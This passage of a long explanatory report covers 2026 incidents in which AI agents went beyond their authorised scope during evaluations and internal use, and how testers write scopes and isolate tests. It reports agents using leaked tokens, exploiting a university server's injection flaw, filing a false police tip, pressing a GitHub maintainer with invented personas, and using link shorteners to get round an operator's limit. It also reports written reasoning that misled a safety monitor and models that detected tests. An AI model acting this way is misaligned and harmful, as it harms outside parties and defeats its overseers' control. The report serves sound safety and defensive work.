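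The Python package shows a larger gap in checking names for conflicts. Nobody had registered the package's name, so a check would have found no conflict, and Mythos 5 could register it for the same reason. Anyone can claim an unused name on a public registry, including the agent under test, so testers need names that nobody else can claim.

The internet standard RFC 2606 reserves domain endings such as `.test`, `.example` and `.invalid`, along with the domains `example.com`, `example.net` and `example.org`. The fictional shop, its supplier and its payment provider all have reserved names of this kind. A private name server inside a test can direct `staging.shop.example` to a test machine, while an agent that looks up the same name on the public internet finds no address. RFC 5737 also reserves three blocks of numeric addresses for documentation, including every address that begins with 192.0.2.

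On PyPI, a tester cannot count on a reserved ending and would have to register a placeholder package under the name in the document. The placeholder would have prevented Mythos 5 from publishing its own package under that name. But Anthropic thinks publishing such a package may have been the intended solution, in which case the placeholder would spoil the exercise. A private copy of the registry inside the simulation would keep the exercise solvable without involving the real PyPI.

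The placeholder also might not protect the security vendors' scanners, which checked new packages in general and might well have installed a harmful one under any other name. It does remove the reason to publish such a package, since the fictional developers would install only the package named in their instructions.

A model that sees a company website on a reserved domain, such as one ending in `.invalid`, has good grounds to conclude that the company is fictional. It may then recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it would on a real site. Testers can avoid this by buying an ordinary domain, which looks like any other and which nobody else can register while the tester keeps it. The tester has to keep it even after the exercise ends, because a lapsed domain becomes available again and old exercises tend to be reused.

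The objection was also weak for Irregular's tests, because the prompt already stated that the models were in a simulation. An obvious domain ending might even have helped. If every target ends in `.test` and the prompt states this, a real company's domain is clearly outside the exercise, and a program can check the ending without relying on the model's judgment.

Names can only do so much, however. The table sets the proposals against the four incidents.

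| Incident | Rechecking names before each run | Reserved or tester-owned names | Blocking outside connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the matching name | Would help if the check found obscure domains and near matches | Would have removed the exact match; a similar name could still mislead | Would have prevented it |
| Mythos 5 and the Python package | No; the name was unused | A placeholder would have removed the reason to publish | Would have prevented it |
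| The research model and its target's neighbours | No; the model scanned network addresses | No | Would have prevented it |
| The early Opus 4.6 and a third party's machine | No; the name played no part | No | Would have prevented it |

### The connection, the instructions and a way out

Blocking outside connections is the strongest of these measures. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Irregular does not want this to be permanent. It argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can underestimate what they could do with a model.

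If testers restore some access, they could use an egress filter, which limits the outside hosts a machine can reach from the network's edge. The PyPI incident shows that the list of permitted hosts would need care. A tester might reasonably allow PyPI so that the agent can install tools, but the filter would then also have to stop the agent from publishing there. A download-only copy of the registry would let the agent install tools without letting it publish.

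Anthropic says checking every path to the internet before the evaluations began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A simple start would be to try opening a public website from each test machine, including the targets. In the third incident the connection ran through the target machines, so checking only the agent's own machine could have missed it.

Monitoring is harder in these exercises than in ordinary use, because a model that is doing its job looks like an attacker. Irregular compares this to finding a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack". The model's false belief can also mislead the monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems over the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A simpler alarm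 would go off whenever a machine that should be offline contacts a public address, regardless of the model's intentions. Anthropic says it has since introduced live monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

Clearer instructions would help too, though probably less than Anthropic first hoped. In July, the company thought Claude probably would never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. In the September replays, it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of cases when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns had followed. The recorded runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. A rule at the top of the prompt might work better than a reminder partway through an attack because it could prevent the first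 wrong step. However, the 82 percent figure for Mythos 5 comes from an exercise that did state its scope.

An agent that cannot complete its task also needs a permitted way to give up. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that the model could use a command to end the task and give its reasons, without penalty, if a fault had made the task impossible. In every replay that started from the point where the model discovered its target was gone, it gave up within four turns, before attacking anyone else. The command also has to work. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going.

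## A written scope that left the open internet undefined: the UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave its agents internet access deliberately, whereas Irregular's agents got it by mistake. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, some of AISI's agents used that access to target real people and organisations. AISI had listed in its prompt the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but it did not specify what they could do on the rest of the internet.

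### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI ran the test on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that resemble those of a real organisation. An agent had to break into three connected networks and retrieve a flag. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave agents open internet access so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

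In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not approved. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of scope, compared with one of the 35 Sol runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long effort, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

That agent, running on Mythos 5, searched GitHub for words related to the exercise. It found an unrelated public project, proposed a change containing harmful code, and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Sol's actions were milder. It used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it made a server on its own test machine reachable from the internet. OpenAI explains that AISI counted these as unsanctioned because they involved real outside accounts and services and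 the task did not require them.

AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, by alert people rather than technical barriers. It learned of the problem on July 28, when general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### Out of scope, but still in the sandbox

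A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the software inside it can reach, and an agent escapes it by defeating one of those limits. An agent goes out of scope when it does something nobody authorised, whether or not it had to defeat a limit to do it. AISI's agents went out of scope without escaping. They used the connection AISI had given them, and none tried to break into AISI's other systems.

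The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face the same month did both. Robinson (2026) describes how they started without direct internet access, exploited a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplies software packages, and moved to a machine that was online. He also describes an intermediate case, in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used GitHub to copy the answers to its test. The testing firm's network filter left GitHub reachable so that agents could install packages, but the testers had never meant to let them use it to copy answers.

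The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating the summer's disclosures as one kind of failure will lead to the wrong repairs. OpenAI had a flaw to fix, whereas AISI had no barrier to repair because it had intended a boundary on the open internet but hadn't enforced one. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was most surprised that AISI had put no network restrictions on these agents, and found the attacks unsurprising given that. AISI now plans to require a justification for internet access in each test. An agent that works on websites will still need at least some access, so its written scope has to cover pages beyond the starting one.

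### The missing line

AISI gives several causes. The agents were persistent, and the task was hard. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. The misconfiguration cannot fully explain the behavior, since agents did the same in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody was watching the runs live. AISI also had not instructed the agents on how to use the internet or told them not to manipulate people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed these instructions.

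In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) concludes from the prompt AISI published that the models broke no rules. He writes that they found loopholes, like a genie granting a wish too literally. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that Anthropic responded similarly, saying the prompts set no specific restrictions on internet use.

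The wording leaves room for this reading. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up study, reproduces the notes that Mythos 5 was working from in the most serious run. The notes name three target networks and list the agent's own network, a support network and one server as out of scope. The agent's own network is separate from the three targets, so AISI had no need to exclude it if everything outside the targets was already forbidden. A literal-minded reader could infer that only the things AISI named as out of scope were forbidden, and AISI had not named GitHub. The general instructions also told the agent not to give up if its first approach failed.

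A human contestant with the same prompt would still have known not to trick a stranger into running harmful code. The prompt's wording can explain why the agent found no rule against doing this, but it can't explain why the agent needed a rule to avoid it.

### Measuring the behaviour in simulation

AISI wanted to know whether the incident was a fluke, so Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) built a test of 100 simulated security exercises, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that the real target uses, so that the target installs it. Each exercise had a stated target, an internet connection that seemed to be on by accident, and notes describing many hours of failed attempts. The notes did not suggest attacking anyone outside the exercise. Another AI model generated all the replies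 from websites and machines, so the agent could not harm anyone. The researchers ran each exercise for up to 200 turns and repeated it five times, again with the classifiers off.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside project in 29 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 percent, and the older GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer exercises, never did.

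These figures don't measure how often Astra would do this in ordinary work. The researchers wrote the exercises to bring out the behaviour, and the classifiers would probably have blocked much of it. Astra may also have detected that its surroundings were artificial, which the researchers think drove some of its behaviour. When AISI repeated the test for its November study, Astra's reasoning in 89 percent of runs included a statement that its tools were returning fabricated results. But many runs ended while the agent was still trying to set up an account, so a longer test might have produced more attacks.

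The November study covered eight models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A low score in this table is not always reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, which a more capable model might get past. Anthropic's newer models mostly held back because the attack was out of scope or harmful, but they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a task that did not look like a test.

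OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published as Astra's release began, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, which is nearly the opposite of AISI's finding about the two models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Both results may be right, because a model can improve in common situations while getting worse in rare ones, and ordinary coding tasks rarely leave an agent with an open connection after a day of failed attempts.

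OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. AISI's findings about why Astra acted as it did are therefore less certain, since they rely heavily on reading its reasoning.

### What clearer wording changed

After the Irregular incidents, Anthropic supposed that a clearer scope would have kept its models off the internet. Souly and colleagues at AISI tested a version of this idea on the ten exercises in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing. They added one line to the prompt: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Astra took unsanctioned action against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs without the line and in 4 of 49 with it.

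That is a large effect for a short sentence that only stated what a careful reader would have assumed, since the original prompt listed the networks in scope and the public internet was not among them. At least for Astra, this supports Schneier's view that the models were exploiting a gap in the wording. However, the experiment covered only one model in ten simulated exercises, and Astra could have taken the extra line as a hint that the test was about scope. Four violations in 49 runs is still too many when a violation could affect a real project.

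The loophole explanation fits Mythos 5 less well. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, an agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited this summary in the most serious July run, then resumed the run from just before Mythos 5 proposed the harmful change. They added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the attack would affect real people, and that the maintainers were not authorised targets. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

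The institute then added a section ordering the agent not to attack the maintainers and to undo what it had already done. With this direct order, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs, whereas telling it that the maintainers were out of scope had made no visible difference. Similarly, in Anthropic's replays of Opus 4.7, proof that a company was real did little, but a note forbidding access worked.

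The three failures are less damning than they look because the order appeared in the agent's own notes, where an operator would not normally put it, and the same notes still listed steps for continuing the attack. But summaries also contributed to the problem. In the original run, Mythos 5's summary called the real maintainers "personas", which made a guess read like a fact. On long tasks, operators would do well to copy the scope word for word into each new summary instead of letting the agent paraphrase it.

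AISI also found a weakness in the usual advice to ask when in doubt. In the ten selected exercises, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82 percent of runs. The same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 percent of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking first is better than not asking, but it offers no protection if the reply always tells the agent to proceed.

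### How security testers write a scope

Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, have had to solve this problem too. Much of their work would be a crime without permission, so the two sides agree on written rules of engagement beforehand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes these rules in Special Publication 800-115, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). They give testers authority to carry out defined activities without asking again each time.

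The guide's template covers more than addresses. It has fields for the systems testers may attack, an "exclude list" of those they may not, permitted and forbidden activities, and the schedule. It also covers how to handle the data testers find, whom to contact, and what should make them stop. An exclude list is safe in this setting because the testers work under a contract and can phone the client when they find something unexpected.

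A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who finds and reports a security flaw. The company never meets most participants, so its published policy has to be clear without any discussion. Such policies usually name the sites and apps that participants may test. They commonly forbid overloading a service or deceiving its staff, and require researchers to use their own accounts and to stop if they reach someone else's data.

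The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a template for the policies under which federal agencies accept reports of flaws. Under the template, any service that the policy doesn't expressly list is out of scope, including connected services, and anyone who is unsure should get in touch before starting. The line that Souly and colleagues added to their prompt sets the same default.

An agent resembles a bounty hunter more than a hired tester because it often has only the written scope to go on, but it doesn't fear prosecution as a bounty hunter does.

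### A scope statement for the checkout test

The statement below could replace the one-line instruction that the fictional shop's developer gave the agent.

| Line in the statement | Ambiguity it removes |
|---|---|
| Test the checkout at https://staging.shop.example by buying one kettle, and report any faults. A report that the checkout does not work is a complete result. | Whether the agent must get an order through by any means |
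| On that site you may read pages, fill the basket and place orders. Do not change settings or delete anything. | Whether access to the staging site includes its administration pages |
| At https://login.example.org you may only sign in. | Whether a redirect to another company's site brings the whole site into scope |
| In the payment frame from https://pay.example.net you may enter the test card, after you have found a key beginning `pk_test_` in the checkout page's source. If you can't find one, stop. | Whether the payment is real, which the address does not show |
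| Do not open www.shop.example, even if a staging page links to it. | Whether the shop's ownership of both sites makes the live one fair game |
| Use only the test account supplied with this task. Do not create accounts or use any password, key or token that you come across. | Whether finding a credential amounts to permission to use it |
| Enter only the supplied name, address and card number. Leave customer records out of your report. | What to do if the staging copy contains real customers' data |
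| Place at most five orders, and finish by 17:00 UTC today. | How much testing is enough, and whether the permission is still valid tomorrow |
| Anything not listed here is out of scope. Your browser may load the images, fonts and scripts that a permitted page needs, but do not open or use those sites yourself. | What to do about the supplier's page, GitHub and every other site that the developer didn't think of |
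| If you are unsure, or cannot finish within these limits, stop and report. Only a message from the developer that names the address and the action extends this scope. | Whether a general instruction to continue counts as approval |

The sixth line would have covered both the token the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file and the one Sol picked up on GitHub. The last line addresses Astra's habit of treating an automated reply as consent, but it works only if the developer reads the agent's questions.

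The default for unlisted destinations matters more than any other line in the scope. If the default is to allow them, the author has to predict every bad destination, and nobody can list every stranger on the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded a few answers in which Mythos 5 cited the out-of-scope list as support for its belief that the maintainer was simulated. They point out that no such list would name an unrelated person anyway. If the default is to refuse, a forgotten entry usually means that the agent stops too early and the developer has to add a line, which is annoying but takes little effort.

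Default refusal doesn't suit some tasks. For example, a developer who asks an agent to find out what other shops charge for the same kettle can't list those shops in advance. The scope can instead let the agent read any public page as an ordinary visitor but send state-changing requests only to listed sites. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, so its scope could similarly have allowed downloads and forbidden new accounts, posts, messages and uploads. That would have explicitly ruled out the approach to the GitHub maintainer.

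A program outside the model can check some of these lines, such as the host, the number of orders and the deadline. It can't easily check whether a customer record belongs to a real person or whether the agent should be unsure, so following those lines still depends on the model.

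## Agents on other people's live websites, and the owner's permission

Irregular and AISI had told their agents to attack something, but on October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported on Claude models that had overstepped on other people's websites during more ordinary work, such as searching the web, filling in forms and analysing data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds. Models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms they shouldn't have, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on one of their own tools.

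Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies and briefed the White House, but left the organisations' names out of the report, partly at their request. Two owners, the Philadelphia police and the state of Georgia, have since spoken about their own cases.

### The false police tip

The model in the Philadelphia case was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic describing the model's task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The model was given a random page, made up something a visitor might do there, then carried it out.

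On July 18, at 11:27 p.m. local time, the model filled in the tip form on a page about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The page didn't describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting "anything destructive", but not from submitting forms. They had the same weakness as AISI's prompt, which listed forbidden actions and left everything else open. A person might well call a false homicide tip destructive, but the word could also mean only deleting or damaging something, and the model may have read it that way. It left the optional name and contact fields blank, which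 followed the rule on personal data but meant that the police had nobody to call back.

From the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says its view may change with further analysis. That reading is plausible, given the task. Whatever the model's intent, the police department received an anonymous claim to have seen someone near the scene of a killing.

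The department's system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, which would have reviewed it. The police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. Officials did not explain why the system flagged the tip, so it's hard to know whether it would flag a similar one.

Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, more than ten weeks after it happened. The police say the company told them on October 7 and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026). ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) says Anthropic notified them on October 8, after finishing its technical checks. The police were therefore notified nine or ten days after the discovery. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

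The department could hardly have found the problem by itself, because an anonymous tip in a spam folder doesn't look like an AI company's test. Detection therefore depended on Anthropic reading its own records. The company started reviewing transcripts in July, but according to ITmedia it concentrated at first on cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It later turned to tests that deliberately used real websites, and to training environments and its own staff's use of Claude. Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour, so there are a great many transcripts to read.

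### Why a practice form is a real form

When someone submits a web form, the browser sends the server the contents of the fields and some technical details about itself. The server then runs whatever code its owner wrote to handle submissions, which might save a record, email a member of staff, open a case or start a legal deadline. The request doesn't include the sender's reasons, so the server handles a submission made as an exercise like any other.

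A staging copy is safe for practice because its owner has kept it separate from anything that matters, or at least tried to. The owner of a live form has no reason to do this. Stripe offers a test mode because developers need to try out payments before they take real ones, but a police tip form has no test mode and is meant only for people with information to report.

The sender also can't reliably undo a submission. An agent that puts a kettle in a basket on www.shop.example can take it out again. But if it sends a wholesale enquiry through the form on www.supplier.example, someone at the supplier may spend time reading it, checking the stock and writing a reply, and a second message explaining that it was a test can't undo that.

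Two other cases from Anthropic's review show how an agent can submit a form unintentionally. In one, the evaluators told Haiku 4.5 to complete a form but stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page first. Some sites show a summary page with a second button that sends the form, but others send it when the visitor presses the first button, and the button's label often doesn't make clear which will happen. To follow the instruction, the model therefore had to identify the last step. An instruction to fill in the fields and press nothing would have been easier to follow, although not completely safe, since some forms save a draft while the visitor is typing.

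The other case closely resembles the fictional shop's problem. The evaluators had prepared a practice copy of a government form for an unreleased research model. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the form on the real government site. Because the task was to submit the form, using the version at a public address might have looked like sensible troubleshooting when the practice copy was missing.

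When staging.shop.example is down, an agent testing the shop's checkout could do the same thing by searching for the shop, finding www.shop.example and placing the order there. The shop's scope statement addresses this by making a report that the checkout doesn't work an acceptable result. The government form is also a reason to make the real site unreachable during the exercise, because the evaluators had built a copy and it protected nobody once it failed.

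### An error message, a settings file and a short link

Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning the model works around an obstacle when it can't finish the task as given. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task.

Judging by the published details, the most technically serious of these incidents involved Claude Mythos Preview and a university. While working on a scientific analysis, the model tried to use a tool that the university offers to the public on its website, but the tool returned an error. The model looked for another way and found a script on the same server that would return any file a visitor requested, including the script's own code. In that code, the model found an injection flaw, which allowed part of a visitor's input to run as a command. (This is an ordinary software flaw, not prompt injection.)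 The model used the flaw to run its calculations on the university's machine.

Anthropic considers all of these cases significantly less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July and September, and says they had minimal real-world impact. The claim about impact is probably right, since the model was trying to get the result of a calculation and nobody has reported lasting damage. But the university case weakens Anthropic's earlier view that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. While working on a scientific task, the model found a security hole in a stranger's server and ran commands through it. The case shows that a model can do this without being told to attack, though not that such behaviour is common.

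The university had allowed the public to use its analysis tool. That permission covered sending data to the tool and getting back a result or an error. It would be strange to read it as covering whatever else the server could be made to do. An allowlist of addresses wouldn't have helped, because the tool and the faulty script were on the same website.

In two cases Claude Mythos 5 obtained public data that the owner provided only for a fee. One involved a local government's online property map. The government's site sends each visitor's browser a settings file that the map needs to work, and this file contained working access tokens. The model took these tokens and used them to query the map's server directly. ITmedia describes a further case, in which a site required visitors to agree to terms before using its data. Mythos 5 used another application on the same site to carry out the agreement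 step and get the data.

In each of these cases, the site had in some sense supplied the means of access. The map's tokens went to every visitor, as Stripe's publishable keys do, but the local government seems to have intended them only for drawing the map. A technically skilled person might do what Mythos 5 did and think little of it, but that person has usually decided to do it and can be asked about it. The person who set the agent's task may not have known there was a fee.

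The link shorteners are a smaller matter, but they affect how an operator can limit an agent. Anthropic caps the length of web addresses that some of its fetch tools will open, to protect against injection attacks and other unwanted actions. When several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, came across addresses over the limit, they used free services that create a short address that redirects to the long one. The tool then received only the short address. A redirect can get around any check that covers only the first address, including a check on which sites an agent may visit. Anthropic had set the limit, so the models were getting around their own operator's rule as well as using an outside company's service.

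### Vote totals from Georgia

The second case involving paid data happened outside any test, while a researcher at Anthropic was using Mythos 5 for work. The model learned that a state agency's public dashboard gives a token to any visitor, and it used one to query the database behind the dashboard without paying.

This appears to be the case that Georgia and Anthropic confirmed on October 25. According to Under30CEO (2026), a business website, Claude was working on an internal statistics project when it found an old snapshot of a state agency's site. The snapshot showed how the dashboard issued tokens. Nobody had asked the model to request a token, but it did, and it retrieved vote totals. Georgia's Secretary of State's office says the model did not touch the voter file or the registration system. Anthropic adds that the model changed no records and retrieved none about individual voters.

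Anyone could have worked out the same totals from records that the state sells, so the information wasn't secret and the harm, if any, was an unpaid fee. The case became national news partly because it involved election data shortly before the midterms, and a headline about an AI system and Georgia's votes sounds much worse than what happened.

Still, the researcher's permission and Georgia's were both missing or at least doubtful. The researcher had asked the model for help with statistics, not to collect data from this source. Georgia had made the dashboard public, which surely allows people to look at it, but it sold the underlying records, which suggests that it did not intend visitors to query the database for free. If the researcher had told the model to fetch the totals, that would have given it the researcher's permission but not Georgia's.

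A scope that lets an agent "read any public page" doesn't limit how the agent reads. An agent comparing other shops' kettle prices could open the product pages, as a customer would. It could also find the service that supplies those pages with prices and send it ten thousand requests to get the whole catalogue. Both count as reading, and neither changes anything on the server. To exclude the second method, the developer has to specify that the agent may use a site only through its pages, at roughly a person's pace, and may not use tokens it finds in a page's code.

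### Why Anthropic cut off the live internet

Anthropic had already cut off live internet access in its cybersecurity evaluations and some other high-risk ones. After the October findings, it extended the cutoff to all internal evaluations. The cutoff will last until the company has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch behaviour of this kind, which implies that they hadn't reliably done so before.

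The company also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Developers use public tests of web search to compare their models, but these tests run on the live internet by default, so a developer that stays offline can't produce comparable scores. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by building test sites that stand in for the real ones.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic has also added tools that automatically detect and block unsafe web actions. When the company tried them on the reported cases, they blocked every one. This is a weak test, because the company already knew about those cases. Anthropic has not published how many new cases the tools stop or how much legitimate work they interrupt, which would be better measures.

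Anthropic is also changing how it trains the models. It is fixing or removing training environments that had rewarded models for working around the restrictions on their tools, and it is extending alignment training, which had focused on coding, to web search and computer use. If the earlier training did teach models to look for workarounds when they are blocked, clearer prompts would solve only part of the problem.

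The cutoff applies to evaluations, so it would have prevented the Philadelphia tip but not the Georgia query, which happened while an employee was using Claude for work. For internal use, Anthropic relies on the new blocking tools, which are active for most such use. As Search Engine Journal notes, the report announces no change to web access in customer products. It also doesn't estimate how often customers' agents do similar things.

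### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

In most of the cases so far, the person running the agent would not have approved of what it did. Disputes are harder when the user wants the action but the site's owner objects, as in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. A customer can ask the assistant to buy something on Amazon, and it will use the customer's account to find the product and place the order. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing a computer "without authorization", and a similar California law.

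Amazon alleges in its complaint that it had told Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of the store, and that the agent presented itself to Amazon's servers as an ordinary Chrome browser. When Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon argues that a customer can decide what to buy but can't let another company into Amazon's computers after Amazon has refused.

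Perplexity replies that the agent belongs to the user and has the user's rights. The customer is allowed to log in and shop, and Comet does this on the customer's instructions, with login details that stay on the customer's device. Perplexity argues that a shop shouldn't be able to forbid this help if it can't forbid people to use a particular browser or bring a human assistant. It also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising business, since an agent that goes straight to the product doesn't look at ads.

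The closest precedent favours Amazon. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their accounts from several social networks in one place, and its users gave it permission to enter their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop, then blocked its IP addresses, but Power Ventures carried on from other addresses. In 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had expressly refused. The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the federal law.

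Perplexity can try to distinguish its case by arguing that Comet runs on the customer's machine, whereas Power Ventures connected to Facebook from its own computers. This makes it less obvious that Perplexity is the one accessing Amazon. The argument is somewhat persuasive for a browser that only displays pages, but less so for an assistant whose decisions come from a model on Perplexity's servers.

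In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She delayed the order to let Perplexity appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then temporarily put the order on hold.

Neither step decided the case. To grant a preliminary injunction, a judge has to find that the plaintiff is likely to win, based on evidence that hasn't been tested at trial. A temporary hold is an even weaker sign of who will win, because appeals courts often grant one just to give themselves time to consider the request. The March ruling does show that at least one federal judge was willing to treat the customer's consent and the owner's consent as separate requirements for an AI agent, as the Ninth Circuit had done for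 Power Ventures.

The Comet case doesn't settle what happens when a website's owner has said nothing. Amazon had objected directly and put up a barrier, which most website owners have not done. An agent that openly identifies itself and stays away when asked is in a much better position than Comet was, though no ruling in the case guarantees that such an agent is safe.

The ruling also concerns password-protected accounts. The law has been more permissive about pages that anyone can open. LinkedIn told a company called hiQ to stop collecting data from public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit concluded that collecting public data probably isn't access "without authorization", even after such a demand. HiQ still lost later in the case because it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. So an agent can comply with computer-access law and still leave its operator liable for breach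 of contract.

Georgia's dashboard falls between the two. It used a token, which suggests restricted access, but it gave the token to every visitor, which makes it more like a public page. The property map is similar. Neither Amazon's case nor hiQ's decides whether such a token counts as a barrier.

### What an owner's permission covers

Even if a court gave Perplexity everything it asked for, most of Anthropic's cases would remain unresolved, because the law on access covers who may enter a site, and those cases often depended on what the agent did after entering. For example, the Philadelphia police tip form was open to the whole public, so Haiku 4.5 didn't need a password or have to bypass a barrier. But the form was meant for people with information about the killing, and Haiku 4.5 had none. A user couldn't have fixed this by approving the submission, because a user has no authority to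 approve false evidence on behalf of the police.

This means that on every site the shop doesn't own, the shop's developer has to consider the site owner's wishes as well as their own. At pay.example.net, the provider's documentation permits test cards in test mode, and the developer's instruction doesn't extend that permission if the frame turns out to be live. If the supplier blocks the agent from www.supplier.example, the developer shouldn't let it try again under another browser's name, but can write to the supplier and ask for permission.

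## Chrome's synthetic web: test sites at real addresses

A developer that keeps its agents off other people's websites, as Anthropic now does in its evaluations, needs somewhere else to test them. In November 2026, Google described how its Chrome security team tests auto browse, a feature in which an AI agent visits sites and fills in forms for the user. The team uses a private imitation of the web whose sites appear at the addresses of the real ones, so an agent that opens www.youtube.com gets a page that Google generated.

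Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* gives two reasons not to train and test agents on the real web. Doing so requires thousands of actions on hundreds of sites, and some of those actions could do harm. The web also keeps changing, but every test run should start from the same clean state.

### One request, from address to page

In Google's example, a user asks the agent to download the latest episode of a podcast from their YouTube account. The instruction contains no web address, so the agent works out that it needs www.youtube.com and opens it in a copy of Chrome with no visible window. This copy runs in a sandbox built with gVisor, software that isolates a program from the rest of the machine.

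A browser normally looks up a site's numeric address and connects to it over the internet. Here the sandbox captures the connection and passes it to a local proxy, a program that answers in place of the real server and sends back the generated site.

Chrome would usually refuse to show this page, because impersonating a website this way is a well-known attack. To prevent it, a site using `https` needs a certificate that confirms its right to the name and is signed by an authority the browser trusts. Google's proxy creates a certificate for each address the agent requests and signs it with an authority Google created. The team installed that authority in the sandboxed Chrome, so the browser accepts the page without a warning. Using unencrypted `http` wouldn't have helped, since Chrome labels such pages "Not Secure".

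This method doesn't put ordinary Chrome users at risk because it requires administrator rights over the machine. Google has those rights in its own sandbox, but a network attacker doesn't have them on a user's laptop.

The certificate only makes the imitation convincing; the agent's actions stay local because Google's proxy answers the requests itself. *WAREX* (2025) describes a test framework with a similar proxy, which adds delays, error messages and pop-ups to see how agents cope. That proxy also connects to the site's own server, so an order that an agent placed through it could still reach the real site.

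### Why an obvious test address would not do

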